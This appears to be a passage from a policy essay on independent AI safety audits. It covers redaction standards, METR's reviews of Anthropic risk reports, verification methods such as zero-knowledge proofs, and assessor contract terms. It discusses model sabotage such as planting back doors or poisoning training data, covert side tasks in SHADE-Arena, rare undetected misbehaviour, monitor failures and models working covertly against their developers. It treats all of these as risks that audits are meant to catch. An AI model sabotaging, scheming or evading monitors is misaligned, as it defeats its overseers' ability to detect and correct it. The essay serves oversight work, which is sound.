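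A short summary would suit readers who already trust the auditor. In the invented audit, however, it could leave out the 35 per cent, and an outsider could not then judge whether the auditor had been too generous. Publishing the main numbers, refusals and conflicts seems a better minimum and would add perhaps a page. A full account takes more work. Staufer and colleagues concede that it uses time auditors are already short of, especially at small organisations.

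A complete report can still describe a bad audit. McCaslin and colleagues assess only the reporting, and Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report whose authors disclosed that nobody had reviewed the work and explained why. Software that collects published results has the same limit. The tool described in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) can show that a detail is missing, but not whether a score is good enough for a model to be safe.

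### What developers disclose now

Wan and colleagues' index is the broadest measure of what developers publish. Its third edition came out in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as current this October. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. They asked each company to report on its own practices, and gathered the information themselves for the six companies, including Anthropic, that did not.

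The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclose nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

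The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. Some of the decline is real, though. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The total score is a poor guide to audit disclosure because it also covers things like water use and organisation charts. The findings on testing are more useful. Companies generally publish test results but often describe the method in too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test. Only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions, so a model may do well partly because it has memorised the answers.

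Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside bodies, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. No report stated when its findings would expire. The scale is coarse, and questions about choosing an auditor do not fit a developer's report on its own tests very well. METR's reports from 2026 are much more open about access. But only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies required or recommended that reports describe the evaluators' access.

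A newer measure gives little reason to think that developers have become more careful. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that no company scored above a C+ on the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. But the index grades safety practices in general, so a company could get a low grade for poor safeguards even if it described them fully.

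### Would detailed reports discourage testing?

Suppose one developer runs ten tests for dangerous behaviour and reports two failures, while its rival runs two tests and reports none. The first developer probably knows more about its model, but it will get worse press coverage. If that happens often enough, developers may stop running such tests.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept part of this objection. A developer that reveals how little its staff supervise its internal models may attract criticism or a regulator's attention. Publishing only a general summary would reduce the damage to its reputation, but the regulator might still dislike what it finds. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers benefit from discovering a problem before it causes an incident. This is persuasive when the developer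 would bear the consequences of the incident, but less so when the incident would harm other people or the harm might never be traced. They also cite a 2005 finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Unlike most employees, however, a developer that volunteered for an audit can often cancel it.

A legal duty to test and report is stronger than leaving the choice to developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit summaries every quarter. But Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what the summaries must say about internal models. A developer could therefore comply by running a few easy tests and truthfully reporting that it found nothing.

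That is harder if the report must also state how many questions were asked, how much time was spent, which safeguards were on and which subjects nobody tested. In the example of the two rivals, readers would then see eight missing tests instead of a clean record. It also helps if the auditor chooses the tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Some companies test for problems, find them and don't disclose them. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Preventing this would have required a duty to report, and someone outside the company with the access to check what Merck reported. A duty to test would not have been enough, because Merck already had the data.

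## When is it acceptable to withhold evidence from the public?

AI developers sometimes have good reasons to keep audit evidence secret, whereas Merck had no good reason to hide its data on Vioxx. AI developers usually give one of three reasons. Publishing the evidence might reveal trade secrets, such as a training method that a competitor could copy. It might weaken the company's security, for example by showing gaps in its monitoring. Or it might help other people do dangerous things, by explaining how to misuse a model or showing rival developers how to build more powerful models faster.

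Security and misuse are usually better grounds for withholding evidence than commercial harm. A leaked description of a security gap may harm people who have nothing to do with the company, while the developer is the one who loses money from a leaked trade secret, and its customers may even gain from the extra competition. The risk of speeding up rivals is the hardest ground to judge, because a developer that wants to slow a dangerous race would withhold the same facts as one that only wants to stay ahead.

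### Four tests of a redaction

An auditor is often the only outsider who can compare the full version of a document with the public one. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to do this for its report on sabotage risk and to comment publicly on what the company had removed. Sabotage here means a model's own actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning its successors' training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) set out four tests for judging the removals, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied them to Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

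| Test | Question | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the developer remove, and how much? | Fairly small passages on data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote |
| Justification | Does the stated reason fit the hidden text? | Yes: misuse and commercial sensitivity | Broadly: intellectual property for four, public safety for one |
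| Balance | Is the trade between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Does the hidden text matter to the auditor's disagreements with the report? | Yes, for details about computing power and about how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4 | No large influence on METR's conclusions |

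In both reports Anthropic marked each redaction where it had removed text. METR vouched for this in 2025 so that readers could trust the rest of the document to be intact. METR could also compare each label with the redacted text, which ordinary readers can't do. In March it found that one of the four passages Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would have labelled the fifth redaction as protecting operational security as well as public safety. These are minor corrections, but a developer that expects an outsider to check its labels will find it harder to pass off an embarrassing fact as a trade secret.

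METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. It did not quantify these interests, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Its judgment is plausible, partly because some of the most useful evidence was already public. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

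The 2025 review shows that a redaction can be both material and acceptable. To rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, METR used Anthropic's estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the estimate secret but recommended that the public report summarise the evidence. Anthropic then disclosed in the report that it had shared such an estimate with METR, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers still have to take the estimate on trust, but they know that it exists and which conclusion depends on it.

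The materiality test is worded too narrowly. It covers only redactions that matter to the auditor's *disagreements* with the developer, so hidden evidence that persuaded the auditor to agree would not count. METR sensibly read the test more broadly in 2025, when it listed as material the redacted information it had relied on to accept that Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 also held for Opus 4.1. A better test would be whether the hidden evidence changed any of the auditor's conclusions or its confidence in them.

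Developers may also redact the auditor's own text. Before METR published its March review, Anthropic checked it for sensitive information, and METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR disclosed the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. In a LessWrong comment about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato said that METR had removed details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions. Listing redactions this way reveals almost nothing sensitive and helps readers judge whether the missing material could matter to them.

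Auditors can also publish their questions when they cannot publish the answers. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend. METR could not publish the replies, but it published the checklist, so readers who think it left out an important assumption can at least point that out.

### Omissions

The four tests apply to text that somebody wrote and then removed. But in the March review, much of the evidence had never been in Anthropic's report. METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points, and several of the private answers changed its ratings.

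One case concerned reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding it for success on tasks. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR at first recorded a "significant issue" with how little the report disclosed about this scan. Anthropic then sent METR more results and described how staff had reviewed them, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, though a basic check by staff suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest.

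METR's summary tables rate the "adequacy of information" behind each of Anthropic's claims. Under METR's definitions, the original criticism of the scan would have disqualified the claim about training from a "sufficient" rating. The rating is supposed to describe how well the report informs its readers, yet it improved because of answers that are not in the report. METR explains this in the body of its review, but someone who reads only the tables would miss it.

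Some private answers raised new doubts. One test in the report, SHADE-Arena, measures how well a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Private information about the scale of training also made METR doubt that Opus 4.5's good behaviour was strong evidence about its successor.

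METR wrote that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out each of these items. This is understandable, since every report omits nearly everything its authors know, and no developer could mark every omission. But only a few private answers changed a rating, and METR had already tagged several of them in its review, so it could have asked Anthropic about the downsides of publishing each one.

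Publishing some of the withheld evidence seems to carry almost no risk. Anthropic tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. The company wrote that it had not got the model to perform at its best and had little confidence in the results, but it did not publish them. It confirmed privately that performance was low. It later added information on this to the report, and METR dropped its criticism entirely. The 4 per cent figure also seems unlikely to help a competitor or an attacker much.

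Outsiders can sometimes find an omission if the missing facts are in another public document. Anthropic's report said that none of 16 participants in a staff survey believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The model's system card, a technical document that Anthropic publishes with each model, adds that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and that all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It classed the problem as minor, but the survey result looks much less reliable once the reader knows about the changed answers.

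Publishing only the final version of a review can also hide problems in the original report. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then removed two significant criticisms and six minor ones. If METR had published only the later review, the public would not have known that it was milder because Anthropic had improved the report. METR published both versions and recommends reading the earlier one because it assesses the report as METR first received it.

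In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions, so the tests for judging redactions could not be applied. Yet the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and another staff survey. Anthropic summarised the results, and METR again did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

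This report had fewer redactions than the one on sabotage, which had five, but METR concluded that the evidence in its original version was inadequate. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on that evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness because a developer can reduce it to zero by putting less in the report. Auditors therefore need to examine what a conclusion depends on as well as what was redacted.

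### When the hidden evidence is material

Anthropic's August risk report is a harder case because, as Jurkovic and colleagues found, the monitoring examples missing from the public version were material. The passages redacted in March had hardly mattered, but without these examples, even a careful reader of the public evidence would have placed too much confidence in a safeguard.

Anthropic may still have been right to withhold the examples. A detailed account of how a monitor failed could help an attacker, or a model that later read it. But a developer can withhold the details and still say whether they raise or lower its confidence in the monitor. A sentence such as "incidents that we cannot describe here lower our confidence in this monitor" would give an attacker little help and would correct the reader's impression. Auditors should ask for such a statement whenever they find that withheld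 evidence is material.

The same risk report also covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR read the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) compares the wording in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

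The public wording is consistent with 1.97, but also with 1.3. "About two" would have been just as safe to publish and far more informative. None of the three usual grounds for secrecy explains the choice, because the developer had already decided to give readers a number and only had to choose how to state it.

### The November assessment

METR's own study of this acceleration followed in November. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29 with very broad access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, surveys, how much code staff produced and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic considered relevant information too sensitive to share even with METR. METR submitted roughly 100 pages,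 and Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence.

The main conclusions remained intact. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate of that share as about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty.

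The public version also reports that progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. This is a reasonable way to handle secret data, because readers get the result, its margin of error and the reason it differs from the earlier figure, while the scores of individual unreleased models can stay private.

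Readers have much less evidence about future AI progress, which might run into a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas for algorithms. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the coming 12 months, but it said that it was not confident in this assessment and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The public therefore cannot examine the question METR was least sure about, even though the answer affects how quickly dangerous abilities might appear.

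METR conceded in its summary of the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that the report is not transparent about the evidence. Much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into a single picture. Outsiders therefore cannot weigh it themselves or reconcile it with other evidence. METR wrote that outsiders have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

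METR stated that it had covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in a table of what it could and could not discuss or elsewhere in the text. Some of these redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. The table is better than an unexplained redaction because it shows readers which parts of the argument they cannot check, but it does not help them decide whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

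Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post on the day of publication, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing, though he thought it had made the right call. He added that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that he shared many of them.

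McCandlish's argument is strong for methods that competitors could copy directly. If a change in training doubled the company's efficiency, publishing it would let every competitor do the same within months. The argument is less convincing for broader facts, such as whether staff surveys and measured output agree, although even these might help a rival decide where to invest. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public that same month, KSL notes, so it had ordinary business reasons to keep its methods private. McCandlish openly gave both reasons, but outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions safety alone would have justified.

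thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if there could be no report without them. That seems right, because a developer that expected all its research data to be published would not have given METR access. But when evidence is secret, material and open to several interpretations, somebody else needs to check the auditor's reading of it, because one reading is a weak basis for public confidence even if the auditor is honest and competent.

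### Checking a finding while its evidence stays secret

The simplest check is a second auditor with the same access. If two independent groups read the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, the first group's blind spots are less of a concern. A second auditor would have been especially useful in November, because METR reported considerable disagreement within its team. The public would still have to trust that both auditors were independent and that the developer had not shown them the same flattering selection of evidence.

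Nobody seems to have measured how much work a second audit of this kind would take. METR's audit took about 11 weeks and a lot of time from two of the Anthropic researchers who know most about the subject. Someone who only read the unredacted report and tested its reasoning against the main data could finish much sooner, but would be limited to the questions METR chose. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team already does something similar for the company's sabotage reports, and METR read drafts of that team's reviews. But the team's members are Anthropic employees, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation.

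Each additional auditor is another place from which secrets can leak. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

A developer could instead give the complete report to a regulator. Officials could then confirm that each redaction is labeled accurately, and could order the company to act if the law allows it. The public would have to trust that the officials are competent, willing to use what they learn, and able to keep it safe. The regulator would also have to pay for staff who can understand the report. In the November case, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi took up the idea, proposing that Congress ask for the full report and whatever else the company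 knows.

An auditor could make a regulator's copy of the full report more useful, at little cost, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file on the day it signs the report. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that anyone with the file can compute, and changing even one word would change it. It would reveal nothing about the contents to the public, but a court or a later government could use it to prove that its copy is the original.

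#### Secure hardware

For some narrow claims, hardware can reduce how much the public has to trust people. Certain processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip then signs a statement of which program it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running safety benchmarks this way to keep the model's weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer. Anyone can check the signature to confirm that a particular test, run on a particular model, produced the published score.

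This method adds encryption and a signature to an ordinary computation, so it should take far less computation than the mathematical proofs described below. But people have to trust the chip's manufacturer and its design. Researchers have broken several such protections, in some cases by tampering with the machine itself, which is a problem when the developer owns the machine. The signature also doesn't show whether the test is good, so a benchmark that counts refusals would be just as misleading when run on a protected chip.

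#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it or having to trust a chip. ZkAudit, a protocol from 2024, used such proofs to let a developer answer questions about its training data and weights without showing either, but only for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. For a long time, the proofs took too much computing to use on large language models.

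Such proofs have since become much faster. In November 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model wrote a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. After answering a request, the provider produces a proof of about 19 megabytes. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check this proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

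With FlashProve, one H100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, can prove about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Compared with simply running the model, Anthropic still measured an overhead of about 72 times the usual time per chip, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load it tested.

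But an auditor would not need a proof for every reply. Suppose a provider secretly sent one request in a hundred to a cheaper model. A random sample of 300 replies would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from that model. At FlashProve's measured speed, a single chip could generate proofs for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes, and the auditor could check them in about 85 minutes. The provider must not know beforehand which replies the auditor will pick, or it could use the right model for those and the cheaper one for the rest.

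This would solve the problem of confirming that the audited model is the one customers get. But FlashProve can't yet do that for a commercial service. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many conversations contain, and works only with models that activate a fraction of their parameters for each token. Its proofs also apply to a special version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always chooses words by a fixed rule, whereas companies normally serve models that use approximate decimal arithmetic and some randomness.

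Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic to the top choices of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. None matched at every position, so an honest provider using ordinary arithmetic could fail the exact check on all of its replies. Passing a looser check that allows some deviation is weaker evidence. To use the exact check, a company would have to serve its customers the whole-number version, which is the one it can prove.

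Users also have to trust the software. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that one version of the checker is sound, but that version is slow. The fast version has not been proved sound, although the two agreed on every test. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all describe exactly the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

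Hardware checks and mathematical proofs would have done little to verify the November assessment. A proof can show that a file is unaltered or that a model produced a reply, but METR's conclusions depended on interviews, surveys and judgements about what had caused the acceleration, which only people with access can check. Developers may hesitate to use proofs even for the narrower job of identifying a model, because FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. Anthropic does not show its models' architecture even to the METR staff who work inside the company.

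## Who decides what an auditor may publish?

Auditors who work inside a developer sign a contract before they see anything, and that contract largely determines which of their findings reach the public. These contracts have no agreed standard terms, so each developer negotiates with each auditor. In 2026 some auditors negotiated much more freedom to publish than others, sometimes with the same company.

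### Negotiations in the autumn of 2026

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic seems to have softened its position by October 8, and a week later it announced that METR could publish without the company's approval.

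Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted no approval rights over the full text. It said it would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But if OpenAI can remove whatever it considers confidential, it has little need to approve the rest.

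Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies put clauses like this in most of their contracts, usually without harming outsiders. In an audit, though, the confidential facts are often what readers need, such as how the developer trained a model or how much computing power it used.

The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. A developer can retaliate simply by not inviting an auditor back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged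 access "comes at a cost". METR admitted that it softened its Hugging Face report partly to avoid discouraging developers, which suggests that this pressure works even without a threat.

Reuters reported that METR added its own proposals in October, asking developers to accept timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access, as well as private interviews with staff.

### The terms compared

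The main arrangements of 2026 differ most in what the auditor can tell readers about missing material.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer can keep out | What the auditor can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May | METR, after each company approves the non-public evidence | Non-public evidence that the company does not approve | Nothing about a company that withdrew |
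| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Both sides agreed in advance to a broad summary | The full report, and sensitive information in the summary | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Anthropic's first tier | Anthropic | Anything, because it can refuse approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | The auditor | Passages it requires the auditor to redact; for METR, only in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Whether the redactions were justified, without revealing what they hide |
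| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Apollo | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them |

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, based on its tests and analysis. Each company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. Companies could also withdraw without METR announcing it. These terms favour the developers, but METR may have needed to accept them to get four competitors to show an outsider their internal models at the same time.

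METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for their three weeks of work on OpenAI's monitoring in the summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. CNA reports that the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations, and that they expected more transparency in future. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Reuters, also in October, that evaluators can disclose major redactions. METR and Redwood did disclose the restriction itself, so readers know that the summary may have been redacted even if it carries no redaction notice.

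Anthropic grants publication rights by tier. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, and third-tier evaluators also get access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting cautiously makes some sense, since a new evaluator may leak something by accident. But an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to please the company that makes that decision.

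Anthropic also requires outside evaluators of its most advanced models to have expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish, which Infobae describes as freedom without prior restrictions. A first-tier evaluator doesn't have that freedom, so by Anthropic's own standard, that evaluator's review cannot substitute for METR's.

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these for readers. Anthropic cannot veto a report, and METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified, which deters the developer from hiding embarrassing facts as "commercial secrets". But redactions can still leave little evidence in a report, even when the auditor is free to describe what is missing, as happened with the acceleration assessment in November.

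#### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it calls assessors. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company, according to thezvi, who quotes the terms. It will examine whether models could work covertly against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo plans two public reports, one on whether training rewarded such behaviour and one on OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models and how detectable the behaviour would be. Both are to list the questions Apollo could not assess.

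Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower job. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal alignment tests, to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI uses these tests as part of its evidence that its models are safe, so an outside check on their quality could be valuable. But thezvi reports that Transluce cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the tests worked well on public models but badly on a stronger internal one, OpenAI would find out without the public knowing.

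METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader study of monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

Goodfire, which makes tools for examining what happens inside a model, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It also plans to publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair. Hiring experts to fix problems is fine, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

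### What silent removals do to a clean report

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether the auditor can disclose a removal. Suppose one developer in ten has a serious safety problem. The auditor detects 80 per cent of these problems and raises a false alarm at 10 per cent of the developers without one.

In 1,000 audits, 100 developers have a serious problem. The auditor finds 80 of these problems and misses 20. Of the 900 developers without a serious problem, 90 get a false alarm and 810 get a clean report. That makes 830 clean reports, of which 20 are wrong. A reader who put the chance of a serious problem at 10 per cent before the audit can therefore lower that estimate after a clean report to 20 in 830, or about 2.4 per cent.

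If developers remove half of all adverse findings without a trace, another 40 developers with a problem appear clean, along with 45 that had only a false alarm. Of the 915 clean reports, 60 are then wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a problem only to about 6.6 per cent. If developers removed every adverse finding, all 1,000 reports would look clean, and a clean report would leave the chance of a problem at 10 per cent.

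| What the reader sees | Reports | With a serious problem | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report; no removals allowed | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Clean report; half of adverse findings removed silently | 915 | 60 | 6.6% |
| Clean report; all adverse findings removed silently | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Clean report with no notice; auditor discloses every removal | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Report with a notice that the developer removed a finding | 85 | 40 | 47% |

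If auditors may disclose that findings were removed, readers can tell the 85 altered reports from the 830 that were clean all along. A clean report without a notice is as informative as before. A notice is as strong a warning as a published adverse finding, because developers in this example choose at random which findings to remove. Readers still don't learn what the problem is, but they know to ask about it.

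Real redactions are harder to interpret because many hide harmless trade secrets. Suppose developers also redact something harmless in three out of ten of the clean reports. Then 334 reports would carry a notice, and 46 of them, about 14 per cent, would concern developers with a serious problem. That is only slightly above the original 10 per cent, so readers would learn little from a bare notice. If the auditor can add whether a removal affected its conclusions, readers can again tell harmless redactions from those that hide problems. METR has the right to say this about redactions at Anthropic, and Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI.

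Silent removal also hurts developers that never use it. When a contract allows it, readers have to discount every clean report, including the honest ones, and the developer cannot prove that it removed nothing. A developer that expects good results should want its auditor to have the right to disclose removals. The right also discourages removal, because a developer gains much less from hiding a finding if everyone will know it hid one.

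### Withdrawal and delay

A company can hide more by withdrawing silently than by redacting, because withdrawal removes its entire result. Participants in the *Frontier Risk Report* could see METR's private findings before they approved any evidence for publication. The results published in May covered four companies. If a fifth had joined and then left after a bad private report, readers could not have distinguished it from a company that never took part. Any general conclusion about the industry would then rest on the companies that were content with their results.

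Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they know the outcome. An auditor could publish the names of the participating companies before testing starts. Some companies might then refuse to join, so the auditor could instead publish only how many had joined and, later, how many had finished. This would place almost no burden on the companies, and readers could see whether any had dropped out.

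Ending one of the autumn agreements quietly would be harder, because Apollo has announced two reports and people will ask about the other if only one appears. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes sections on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication, but no separate section on ending an engagement early. An auditor's main threat is to leave if a developer obstructs it. It needs the right to announce that it has left and why, because otherwise leaving would only spare the developer an awkward audit.

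Developers have a better case for delay. If an auditor finds a way around a security measure, publishing it before the developer has fixed the problem would help attackers. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of them was time to fix problems before publication. The November terms provide for "responsible disclosure periods", and OpenAI can ask an assessor to postpone a report.

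That reason applies to the technical details but usually not to the conclusion. A finding that a model is unsafe to release is most useful before the release, and a delay of a few months could mean it is published too late to affect that decision. Auditors could immediately publish their conclusion and disclose that a problem remains unfixed, then add the details after a fixed date. If publication instead had to wait until the developer finished its repairs, the developer could take its time over them.

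The time between finishing the work and publishing it has varied a good deal so far. METR and Redwood finished their exercise at OpenAI on August 11 and published the summary on October 22, just over ten weeks later. METR published its acceleration assessment one week after work on it ended. Writing and repairs may account for some of the longer gap, so it does not prove that OpenAI held the summary back.

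### Scope, people and payment

A developer can also limit a report through the agreed scope of the assessment, because even an assessor free to publish everything will have no findings on questions the scope excludes. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment is less expansive than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

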